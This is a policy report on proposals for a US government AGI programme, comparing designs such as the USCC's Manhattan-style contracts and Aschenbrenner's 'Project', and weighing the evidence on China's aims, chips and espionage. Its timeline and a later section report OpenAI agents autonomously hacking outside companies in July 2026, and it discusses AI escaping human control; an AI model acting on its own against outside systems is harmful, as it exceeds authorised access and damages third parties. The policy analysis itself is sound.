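# Proposals for a US government programme to build advanced AI, and the evidence on China's position

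## What is being proposed, and why does China come into it?

Since 2024 a congressional commission, former AI researchers and several policy institutes have proposed that the US government lead or fund an effort to build AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Most of them argue that China will otherwise build it first. In this report, a *national programme* means any such effort, from a state laboratory to a set of contracts with existing companies.

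The best-known proposal is for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It was the first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that Congress created in October 2000 to monitor how economic ties with China affect American security. The USCC holds hearings, usually six a year, and publishes an annual report. It can advise Congress but cannot legislate or fund anything itself. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, two USCC members described their job as looking out for longer-term problems while Congress deals with the day's emergencies.

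*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that does as well as people at all or nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Definitions differ, and writers often treat the two as one. The Commission's definition starts from human-level ability and ends with systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is superintelligence. This is partly understandable. Levin and Maas (2020) pointed out in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that a machine with a high-school pupil's command of English could also memorise all of Wikipedia, so AI that equalled people in every field would beat them in many from the start.

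The Trump administration has recently added to the confusion by regularly calling AI in general "Super Intelligence". The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, for example, deals with today's AI. Its purpose is to protect American AI technology from foreign actors and fraudsters, as Novak reported in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*.

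### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The United States led it, with Britain and Canada as partners, and Major General Leslie Groves of the US Army Corps of Engineers directed it from 1942 to 1946. Nearly 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. Most of the work was industrial. Over 90 percent of the money went into factories and the production of fissile material, and the rest into the weapons themselves. Private firms did much of this work under contract. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, and Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

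The Apollo programme landed the first people on the Moon in 1969. NASA, the civilian space agency, ran it from 1961 to 1972 to meet a goal that President Kennedy had announced to Congress. Here too, companies built the machines. Boeing, North American and Douglas each made one stage of the Saturn V rocket, and Grumman had 7,500 people working on the lunar module. About 400,000 people took part in the programme.

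Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the AGI idea to his colleagues, cited this history in an interview with Axios. He said both efforts "were all contracts with industry", and that an AGI programme would likewise have to work through contracts with AI companies. He is right that companies did the work, but there was no commercial market for atomic bombs in 1942 or Moon landings in 1961. The government invented both products and was their only customer. Today's AI, by contrast, came out of the private sector, from the same commercial logic as search engines and advertising algorithms, as the historian Adam Tooze argued in *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), a Chinese-language column for Caixin. He was objecting to the White House's use of the Manhattan Project as a precedent for its Genesis Mission, a programme of AI for science. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also warned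 that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

Levin and Maas used the comparison more narrowly. In their account, the two programmes shared strategic urgency and high spending, about 0.4 percent of GDP at the peak. An AGI effort could have both without copying the remote laboratory or gathering the scientists in one place.

### Who builds the most capable AI now

Private companies build advanced AI. An AI *model* is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT, and *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) defines a *frontier model* as one of the most capable in existence at a given time. The main American developers in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. In China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu. The Chinese state is more closely involved than the American one, through investment funds and subsidised computing,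 but RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) attributed most of the growth of Chinese AI to innovation at private firms.

The main resource these companies consume is *compute*, the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that they use to train and run models. The United States has tried to limit China's supply through *export controls*, which restrict the sale or rental of advanced chips to China and the sale of the tools for making them. Rental matters because a company can use a chip over the internet without importing it. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, which relays a CNBC report, Chinese firms had gained access to Nvidia chips through data centres in countries such as Malaysia, and the Commerce Department issued a rule against the practice in November 2026. The USCC staff paper *Two Loops* (2026) argued that such controls are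 poorly suited to another part of the competition, the data that China's factories generate as they use AI.

Two features of the AI business make it hard for a developer to keep its lead to itself. The first is that some models are *open-weight*, which means anyone may download and run their trained parameters, or weights (the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an answer). A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and customers can use it only through an app or a paid connection. Several Chinese developers publish their weights, and American firms build on them. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) gives the example of Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, which used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base of its own model.

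The other is *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The June edition of the USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) calls the stronger model the teacher and the other the student. The student skips much of the teacher's costly training, though it usually remains weaker. Researchers have used the technique openly for years, but OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese laboratories of using it without permission, extracting answers on a large scale through fraudulent accounts. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken this way.

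The *capability gap* is the distance between the best American and Chinese models, usually expressed in months. If an American model reaches a certain score on a test in January and the first Chinese model to match it appears in June, the gap on that test is five months. The gap may be different on another test. The October edition of the USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) cautions that such tests often overstate what a model can do in real use.

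### The argument in six steps

The case for a national programme took shape in Washington after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to three ideas that became popular among officials: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Combined with the existing rivalry, these ideas became a reason to stop China from building AGI first. The article argues that this story also served companies that wanted contracts and light regulation. Those interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't make the claims false.

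Written out in full, the argument has six steps.

| Step | Claim | What it concerns | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AGI is near | The technology, in any country | A crash programme starts too early to know what to spend on |
| 2 | Whoever has it first gains a lasting advantage | Strategy | Coming second costs little |
| 3 | China is trying to get it first | Facts in China | There is no race to win |
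| 4 | China could succeed | Facts in China | The United States can take its time |
| 5 | Private firms alone will not secure the US lead | Strategy | The programme buys what the market already supplies |
| 6 | A government programme would secure it, at acceptable risk | Strategy | The programme fails, or does more harm than losing the race |

Some people in the industry say without hedging that AGI is near. "Superintelligence is arriving," Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But a crash programme can speed up the work only once someone knows how to divide the problem into pieces that engineers can work on in parallel. Levin and Maas observed that nobody knew how to do this for the atomic bomb in 1932, so the US government could have spent 40 percent of GDP on nuclear physics that year and still have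 had no bomb by 1935. In 2020 they thought AGI research had probably not reached that point either, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. That is no longer true, but the funding is evidence of what investors believe, which is weaker evidence than a worked-out plan would be.

The claim of a lasting advantage depends largely on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI, up to the point where no human is needed. If it works, the country with the best AI also has the best AI researchers, so its models improve faster than its rival's and a lead of a few months can widen until nobody can close it. Without such a mechanism, it is less clear why a head start should last. The Manhattan Project gave the United States a nuclear monopoly for four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. The claim of a lasting advantage is also in some tension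 with the claim that China could succeed. If a follower can easily catch up through distillation or published weights, there is more reason to fear China but less benefit in getting there first.

Only the claims about China's aims and abilities concern facts in China, and each needs different evidence. Evidence of its aims comes from official plans, budgets and the research its laboratories pursue. China's 2017 plan sets a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030, but that need not mean building AGI. RAND found that policy discussion in Beijing centres on economic and industrial uses, while discussion in Washington sometimes refers to a "race to AGI". Evidence of China's abilities comes from model tests, chip supplies and the extent to which Chinese developers rely on American models. RAND expected China to remain at least a close second, but the argument depends on whether it could come first.

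Private firms' lack of money is a weaker argument for a national programme than it once was. When Levin and Maas wrote, only a few rich states seemed able to afford a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but by 2025 RAND put the cost of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project at $100–500 billion. Advocates therefore have to name something else that companies lack and a government could supply, such as protection against foreign spies.

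The last step matters most and often gets the least attention. Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of humans losing control of AGI. He acknowledged "risks along the way" and said he would rather the United States government had this capability than the Chinese one. His reply addresses who should have AGI but leaves open whether anyone could control it. A programme might also help cause the race it is meant to win. Levin and Maas feared that once governments believe a sprint to AGI can succeed, cooperation becomes much harder to sustain, and an American crash programme would be strong evidence for that belief.

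People who accept that AGI is near can therefore draw the opposite conclusion and call for *pacing*, the deliberate slowing of frontier development. Wang's own position has shifted somewhat. In January 2025, as head of the data company Scale AI, he told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win the "AI War". In the November 2026 post, he urged the whole industry to leave its "default path".

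The conclusion needs all six claims, so doubts about each one add up. If a reader gives each claim an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six are true is about 26 percent (0.8 to the sixth power). At 95 percent each, it is about 74 percent.

Kuiken responded to uncertainty with precaution, telling his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they had thought. This argument requires less evidence, because China only *might* be trying and *might* succeed, provided that the loss would be grave and permanent. But precaution applies to the US programme as well. Even if the chance is small, a hurried effort could produce AI beyond anyone's control, which would also be a grave and permanent loss, so the choice still depends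 on how likely each danger is.

### Timeline

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, where the list begins.

- 2017: China's State Council publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan.
- 2021: The National Security Commission on AI, a US advisory body under Eric Schmidt, warns that the country is not sufficiently prepared for Chinese competition.
- October 2022: The Biden administration imposes broad export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.
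- 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, publishes "Situational Awareness", which calls for a trillion-dollar build-out of compute and energy to beat China.
- 19 November 2024: The Commission recommends a Manhattan-style programme for AGI.
- 20 January 2025: Donald Trump returns to office and revokes Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model the same day.
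- July 2026: The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, tells Congress that more than 15 federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to AI-driven research under the Genesis Mission, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026) reports. In the same month more than a thousand OpenAI agents hack outside companies on their own.
- September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower gains in capability. An opinion column, Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), puts the signatures on an open letter for pacing at over 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories. Leading developers then sign a voluntary accord at the White House.
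- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress.
- 18 November 2026: The Commission publishes its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). On AI, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), it proposes security assessments for sensitive uses of Chinese open-weight models and a further condition on chip exports.
- 20 November 2026: The House Committee on Homeland Security reports on Chinese open-weight models and distillation.
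- December 2026: The outgoing Congress is in its last weeks. The new majorities take their seats in January.

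## What did the US-China Commission recommend, and on what evidence?

The Commission's report of 19 November 2024 made 32 recommendations to Congress. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the AGI programme came first. It is also the first recommendation in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), which also covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. In less than a page, the Commission recommended that Congress set up and fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also recommended that Congress give the executive branch authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and have the defense secretary give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

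### Long contracts and priority orders

Congress usually approves funding one year at a time, so an agency cannnormally promise a supplier money that Congress has not yet approved. Multiyear authority lets the agency sign a contract for several years of purchases, often with a payment to the company if the government cancels. This would suit data centres, which cost billions of dollars before they earn anything, because a company with a guaranteed customer can borrow more cheaply and start building sooner. The Commission asked for broad authority and for funding to match the goal of "U.S. AGI leadership", but it named no sum and did not say which department should sign the contracts.

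The DX rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is based on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president decide whose orders American companies fill first. Orders for national defence are rated DO or DX, with DX taking priority, and ordinary commercial orders are unrated. A company must generally accept a rated order, and must deliver on time even if its unrated customers have to wait. It then puts the same rating on its own orders for parts and materials, so the priority passes down the supply chain.

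Suppose a factory can make 50 electrical transformers by March and has promised all of them to a hospital group. If the government then places a DX order for 50 transformers for its data centre, also due in March, the factory must fill that order first and the hospitals must wait. The factory's copper supplier must also put the rated order first. The Pentagon reserves the DX rating for a few programmes of the highest urgency. In 2007 it gave one to the armoured trucks that protected soldiers in Iraq from roadside bombs.

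A rating changes which orders are filled first but doesn't increase supply. If every item in the "ecosystem" were rated DX, AI orders would go ahead of everyone else's but would still compete with one another. According to the Commission's chapter, Nvidia and AMD dominate the design of advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. The Pentagon could require Nvidia to serve the programme first from whatever TSMC delivers, but American law gives it no such power over factories in Taiwan.

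The recommendation also leaves unclear what the government would get for its money. "Acquiring" AGI suggests that the state would own or at least control it, whereas "U.S. AGI leadership" could mean only that an American company builds it first. If OpenAI built AGI under such a contract, the government would have no special rights over the model unless the contract granted them. The Commission set no conditions on testing the system or keeping it under control.

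### The evidence in the 2024 report

One of the chapter's key findings is that the United States and China are "neck-and-neck" in emerging technologies as a whole, not AI specifically. The Commission added that the leader varies from one technology to another, and gave batteries and electric vehicles as examples of a clear Chinese advantage. On AI, it found the United States ahead in most of what a developer needs.

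| What AI needs | The Commission's findings in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States and like-minded countries have the advantage. The chapter cites an estimate that Chinese firms are about five years behind in mass production of the most advanced logic chips. |
| Compute and cloud services | The United States leads. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 67 percent of the world cloud market, and the three largest Chinese providers about 8 percent. |
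| Models | The United States leads, but China has many government-led and "ostensibly private" projects. |
| Data | Each country has some advantages. |

The chapter cites public plans and speeches as evidence of China's aims. It says that Google's AlphaGo program beat the top Chinese player of the board game Go in May 2017, which Chinese commentators called a "Sputnik moment", and that the State Council published its AI plan two months later. It also describes an "AI+" initiative, announced by Premier Li Qiang, to bring digital technology into traditional industries, and lists military uses such as unmanned systems and data processing. This is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI and use it widely, but a country could want both without trying to build AGI.

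The chapter also gives evidence on whether Beijing could run its own crash programme. China built an atomic bomb by 1964 through a national effort called Project 596, and later state programmes helped produce the Tianhe-1A, for a time the world's fastest computer. But the Commission also quoted Ngor Luong and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had studied the funds Beijing uses to steer capital to favoured industries. They found that most of the funds fell short of their goals, partly because the goals were unrealistic and the management was incompetent.

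These findings could reasonably support the conclusion that the United States had a lead in AI worth protecting, but they do not directly support the idea that China was in a race for AGI.

### Helberg's claim and Lovely's check

One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, made exactly that claim when the report came out. He told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was critical to take the Chinese extremely seriously. Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the US government. He had also taken part in the research. The chapter draws on a hearing held on 1 February 2024, and the transcript, the USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), lists an opening statement by him.

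The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the report on the day of its release, looking for evidence to support Helberg's statement. In nearly 800 pages he found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending the American programme. He asked Helberg for comment but had no reply by publication. Lovely's finding holds for the parts of the technology chapter most likely to contain evidence that China is racing to build AGI. The key findings, the account of Chinese industrial policy, and the sections on chips and computing power do not mention AGI.

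Lovely argued that the Commission's failure to produce evidence that China was racing was informative, since it had the staff, the hearings and the mandate to find some. He did not claim that China wasn't racing. His argument seems right to me as far as published evidence goes, but a government that had secretly decided to build AGI would be unlikely to announce it in an industrial plan.

The Commission may also have seen secret evidence, since the law requires it to report to Congress in classified form as well. Kuiken's appeal to precaution counts somewhat against this, because if he could have shown his colleagues proof, he would have had less need to ask them to *assume* that China could surprise them.

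Lovely also objected that the definition of AGI runs from human-level ability to superintelligence, and he asked which of the two the Commission meant. The two standards are compatible, because any system that meets the second also meets the first. But if a system must meet both, one that only equals the best human experts would not count as success. The difference would matter in a contract, because the company and the government would need to agree on when the work was finished. MeriTalk quoted the definition as "usurp the sharpest human minds", where the report has "surpass", so either the outlet misquoted it or the Commission later corrected the word.

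Lovely also complained about basic errors. The report's technology chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3" in a passage on how the launch of ChatGPT surprised China's AI industry. No product of that name ever existed, and ChatGPT first ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series. Lovely found other slips elsewhere, including a description of OpenAI, which is a company, as "a closed model". The technology chapter also adds 33, 28 and 22 overseas data-centre clusters and gets 81 instead of 83. None of these errors affects whether China is racing to AGI, but they do suggest that nobody with a close knowledge of AI checked the text before it went to Congress, which is a reason to want better evidence for its boldest proposal. Lovely saw a parallel with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist.

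### The commissioners' defence

Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, defended the proposal in a February 2025 interview with Axios. Kuiken justified choosing AGI as the goal by saying it "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". That fairly described the leading American laboratories, but it differs from Helberg's claim because it gives no particular reason to think the Chinese government had made AGI its aim. Kuiken also said the Commission had largely left the design of the contracts to the executive branch.

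The interview took place a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Axios asked whether this had made the matter more urgent. Kuiken repeated the appeal to precaution he had first made before R1 appeared. Schriver called the timing "really quite helpful", because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. R1 strengthened the commissioners' position in one respect, by showing that a Chinese company could get near the frontier sooner than the chapter's findings on chips might have suggested. But the Commission voted before R1 was released, and one company's success is weak evidence of the Chinese government's aims.

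On the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken said that Americans would have to "confront those issues and have those conversations". When Axios asked about regulation, Schriver said he did not think the administration was "completely allergic" to it, and that he would worry more if the United States were complacent while China "surged ahead". Both men therefore treated control as something to work out along the way. Yet the contracts they proposed would have been an obvious place to deal with it from the start. The government could make each payment depend on safety tests, or require a company to pause if its system evaded supervision. Such terms might slow the programme down, which is presumably why they would be unwelcome in a proposal built around a race.

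### What the Commission has proposed since

The AGI programme, a leading recommendation in 2024, does not seem to have returned as one in 2025. The Commission's large technology proposal that November was for quantum technology, which includes computers that could do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines, including those needed to break some of today's encryption. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes the Commission's prediction that "whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, according to the USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025). The public cannot rule out that the Commission returned to AGI in a classified recommendation.

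In March 2026 the Commission published *Two Loops*, a staff paper that fits poorly with Helberg's claim. It was written by Luong, who had joined the staff after the 2024 chapter quoted her research on Chinese investment funds. The paper describes two cycles that feed each other. In the digital one, Chinese companies publish their models, people around the world adopt and adapt them, and the developers learn from the results. In the physical one, factories and robots use AI and generate data that improves it. Luong contrasted this with the American bet on ever larger models and wrote that China hopes to lead through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration", without depending on any one breakthrough. She left open whether Beijing prefers this strategy or has settled for it because China lacks chips.

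The paper repeats the 2024 definition of AGI and compares it with a Chinese term, 通用人工智能, which is often translated into English as "artificial general intelligence". Luong explained that in Chinese official documents the term means AI with broad abilities and does not imply that the AI matches human intelligence. An American who reads only the translation could therefore take a plan for useful industrial software as a plan to build AGI. Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, went further the following month, testifying to a House committee that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

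The Commission also tried to gather evidence in China. In late July 2026 Kuiken led its first delegation there in seven years, and he complained afterwards that the Chinese side had not granted many of the meetings he wanted. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article based partly on Reuters and published by the nationalist Chinese news site Guancha, includes an explanation from Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology. He said Beijing sees the Commission as a participant in policy, so letting technology executives talk to it candidly would carry risks and bring little benefit. If he is right, the Commission's campaign for tougher policies has made it harder for it to find out what Chinese developers are trying to build.

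The Commission's priorities had changed again by August, when it published a report on data. It argued that American AI companies had largely used up the open internet as training material, while China was systematically collecting data from businesses and machines that isn't available on websites. Kuiken, who was by then vice chair, had persuaded the Commission to put AGI first less than two years earlier. He now called for a national data strategy. "This is our most important recommendation," he said, according to Guancha's Chinese translation of his words.

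The annual report of 18 November 2026 follows the same line. One of its two chapters on Chinese technology deals with data and the other with China's attempt to control every layer of AI "from Wafer to Weights", in the words of the USCC. The report makes 30 recommendations, and Radio Free Asia described those on AI in some detail:

- Organisations that want to use Chinese open-weight models for critical infrastructure, national security or sensitive personal data would need an independent security assessment and a permit that expires. Suppliers would have to disclose more about where a model came from.
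- Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale does not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs, including high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.
- A national data initiative would coordinate how federal agencies manage their data and would require people's active consent before companies use their personal information.

Neither Radio Free Asia's summary nor United Daily News' *美國會報告* (2026), which relays the Turkish agency Anadolu, mentioned an AGI programme. Neither outlet listed all 30 recommendations, so the full list may include a minor reference to one, but both would probably have noticed a renewed call for a Manhattan Project. The Commission appears to have replaced the proposal without publicly retracting it. Its new measures would restrict Chinese models, keep chip capacity for American use and organise American data,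 and the case for them does not depend on whether China is trying to build AGI. UA.News reported that the Commission still considers China's shortage of computing power significant.

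## What forms could a national programme take?

The Commission's contracts with AI companies are one possible design. Other writers have proposed or predicted arrangements ranging from a single merged laboratory in a guarded compound to an industry consortium that may not make AGI products.

The best-known version is "The Project", which Leopold Aschenbrenner described in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He called this a prediction rather than a wish, but he also argued that every alternative was worse. He now runs a hedge fund that invests in AI, which gives him a financial stake in the boom he predicted.

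Aschenbrenner expected Washington to change its mind about AI as suddenly as it had about Covid in March 2020, when Congress appropriated trillions of dollars within weeks. One possible trigger was a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own. The attacks by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 came fairly close to that. By December the most visible response was a voluntary accord, which was far less than a government project, but the period his forecast covers runs until the end of 2028.

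Five later designs give the government very different amounts of control:

- In January 2025 a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt proposed several AGI "moonshots" in parallel. One of them would be a cluster, a large group of linked AI chips, on a military base near Washington. The proposal is in the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*.
- Harris and Harris (2025), in *America’s Superintelligence Project*, planned a programme around the threat of Chinese espionage and sabotage. The two brothers, of the company Gladstone AI, had spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 specialists.
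- Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, preferred an open, civilian effort like Apollo. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer.
- The economist Sebastien Laye took the American Covid vaccine programme as his model in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025).
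- Benson Pham, a recent politics graduate, proposed a National AGI Consortium in the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*.

| Design | Who owns the models | Who pays | How secret | Who commands | Private laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Project | Probably a joint venture of government, laboratories and cloud firms | Largely Congress, with "trillions" | Very: researchers work in a secure facility | A government chain of command | Merge, more or less voluntarily |
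| Parallel moonshots | Unclear | Federal funds, plus loans and equity from a state bank | Partly: one cluster is on a military base | A general, under the president's AI adviser | Continue, but the memo leaves nationalisation open |
| Superintelligence Project | A public-private partnership | Investors pay for capabilities, the government for security and control | Very, though China would know it existed | The Energy Department supervises | Build the system inside the partnership |
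| Apollo-style programme | Unclear | The government, alongside private investment | Mostly open | Civilians | Stay independent |
| Warp Speed | The companies, by implication | Mainly the companies | Protected from foreign spies | The government sets goals and coordinates | Stay independent |
| AGI Consortium | The companies | Member firms, with matching federal money | Unclear | A board with a private-sector majority | Stay independent and keep competing |

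### What happens to the companies

Aschenbrenner compared the government's future relationship with the laboratories to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Researchers might therefore never become state employees, even though the merged laboratory would in effect be part of the defence establishment. He noted that this would give private companies an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies help make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies would sell civilian versions, much as Boeing used its work on military bombers to build the 707 airliner. He also wanted allies to join, under an arrangement like the secret agreement in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear research.

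Merging the laboratories pools their chips and talent but ends the competition between them. The Special Competitive Studies Project wanted several approaches to continue, arguing that AGI is not purely a matter of hardware and that the country could afford more than one attempt. This makes sense if the missing ingredient is an idea, but if it is compute, dividing the chips among several projects weakens each one.

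Pham's consortium would stay out of this choice. He borrowed its structure from SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 American chip companies formed in the 1980s when Japan was taking over their market. The companies and the Pentagon each paid half of its $200 million annual budget. The members set the research agenda, and the consortium could not sell chips, so it never competed with them. His AGI version would speed up power connections, share computing time and fund research that helps every developer, such as ways of testing models. Congress would have to renew it every five years. Pham credits SEMATECH with much of the American chip industry's recovery, but those companies were trying to catch up on a product that already existed. A consortium barred from making AGI products would help whoever builds AGI but have little say over how they used it.

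Operation Warp Speed is best known for its advance purchases. In 2020 the government ordered hundreds of millions of doses of vaccines that were still in trials, so manufacturers could start production without fearing that nobody would buy them. The government could similarly promise to buy an AI system that passed an agreed test. Laye wanted the government to define the goal and the tests, fund a few risky projects, coordinate compute and protect the laboratories from spies, but he did not propose advance purchases. His goal was an automated AI researcher that could make ten years of progress in one, and he was "certain" that building it would take only a year with the right coordination.

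Advance purchases would probably achieve less in AI than they did for vaccines, because AI companies already have paying customers and a vaccine trial has a much clearer result than a test for AGI. Laye's emphasis on definitions therefore seems sensible, but he seems overconfident. He cited a workshop of six forecasters and five policy experts as having "confirmed" that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible, but by his own account the participants only expressed significant scepticism.

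Chessen and Martell were less interested in who builds AGI first than in who uses it best. Their programme has seven aims:

- spread AI through the economy, for example with advice offices for small businesses like those that once served farmers
- develop civilian uses in education, health care, government and cyber defence
- pay for research into approaches that companies neglect
- study safety, and protect expensive models from theft
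- collect better data, including records of how experts solve real problems
- expand electricity supply, especially nuclear power
- conduct diplomacy with China to avoid a militarised race

This would be useful even if AGI never arrived, which is an advantage over the other plans. But anyone who expects the first country with superintelligence to gain a lasting advantage will find it too slow. Chessen and Martell reject that premise. They consider the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" misguided and trace it to the Manhattan Project.

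### Is public money the scarce input?

Chessen and Martell equate 0.4 percent of GDP, the share that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each took at their peak, with $100 billion today. That would be right for a $25 trillion economy, but US GDP is now about $31 trillion, so the sum should be:

0.004 × $31 trillion = $124 billion

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is about 2.3 percent of US GDP. If Congress matched Apollo's peak spending as a share of GDP and gave all the money to AI, it would add only about 17 percent to the four companies' planned spending.

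The comparison isn't exact, because the companies' total also includes spending on things like Amazon's warehouses and the servers that run finished products for customers. Even if only a fifth of it went into developing better AI, that would be $145 billion, more than the historical peak. A lack of public money is therefore not what limits the building of data centres. Aschenbrenner's "trillions" from Congress could add substantially to this spending, but $1 trillion in a single year would be about eight times the peak share of either programme.

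Harris and Harris came to a similar view in April 2025. They expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion that year, and wanted private investors to keep paying for AI capabilities in return for a share of the profits from any model the project could safely sell. They thought investors had little reason to fund security, oversight or research on controlling the system, so the government would pay for those. They also asked for "no-year" money, which an agency can carry over from one fiscal year to the next, so that budget disputes in Congress would not freeze the work.

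Power and permits are also scarce. Pham wrote that new AI data centres in some important areas wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Money from Congress would not shorten that wait by itself, but a government can change the rules or offer military land, which is one reason the Special Competitive Studies Project gave for putting a cluster on a base.

The government could also gather the country's chips into one effort. In *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* (2025), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that a US project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (basic calculations) by the end of 2027, even with limits on electricity. That would be about 500 times the largest run at the time of publication and 10,000 times the run that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The estimate assumes strong political support and spending on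 compute at about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peak.

Companies have since kept scaling up without a national project. According to Epoch AI's summary page, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest runs are growing about fivefold a year. If that rate held from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run at the end of 2027 would be about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a seventh of Epoch's figure for a national project. Companies would reach the full figure in about the spring of 2029. So even if everything had gone to plan, the project would have reached that scale a little over a year before companies. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* supports this, projecting that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time of writing.

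A year could matter a lot if AI starts to improve itself, but building enough computing capacity would be an enormous task. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. He expected the company's Wisconsin site to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, Wisconsin alone would need 44 months for Epoch's run. To finish in 100 days, roughly as long as GPT-4 took, the project would need about 13 sites of that size working together.

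A national project can probably no longer meet Epoch's date. A project that started in 2025 would have had at least two years to find power and chips, while one that started in December 2026 would have about a year. The later project's best chance of meeting the date would be to take over sites that companies have already built, which requires legal authority more than money.

### Secrecy and security

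Harris and Harris based their design on protection from spies and saboteurs. They wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated the leading American laboratories. If so, faster American progress could help China as much as the United States. They therefore wanted to delay Chinese AI and secure the American laboratories before pushing ahead with research on superintelligence. Delaying Chinese AI would involve active operations against rival projects, because the specialists they interviewed did not believe defence alone could work.

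A former special forces operator told them that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data centre worth about $2 billion. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. A fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. They also worried about baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server even when it is switched off. One Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of them, so a spy who compromised its products could get into data centres across the United States.

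Readers can't check much of this, because the brothers relied heavily on unnamed people and redacted long passages. They also point to public cases, including that of a former Google engineer who passed AI secrets to Chinese companies. Such cases show that China-linked theft is a real problem, but not that China has access to every leading laboratory.

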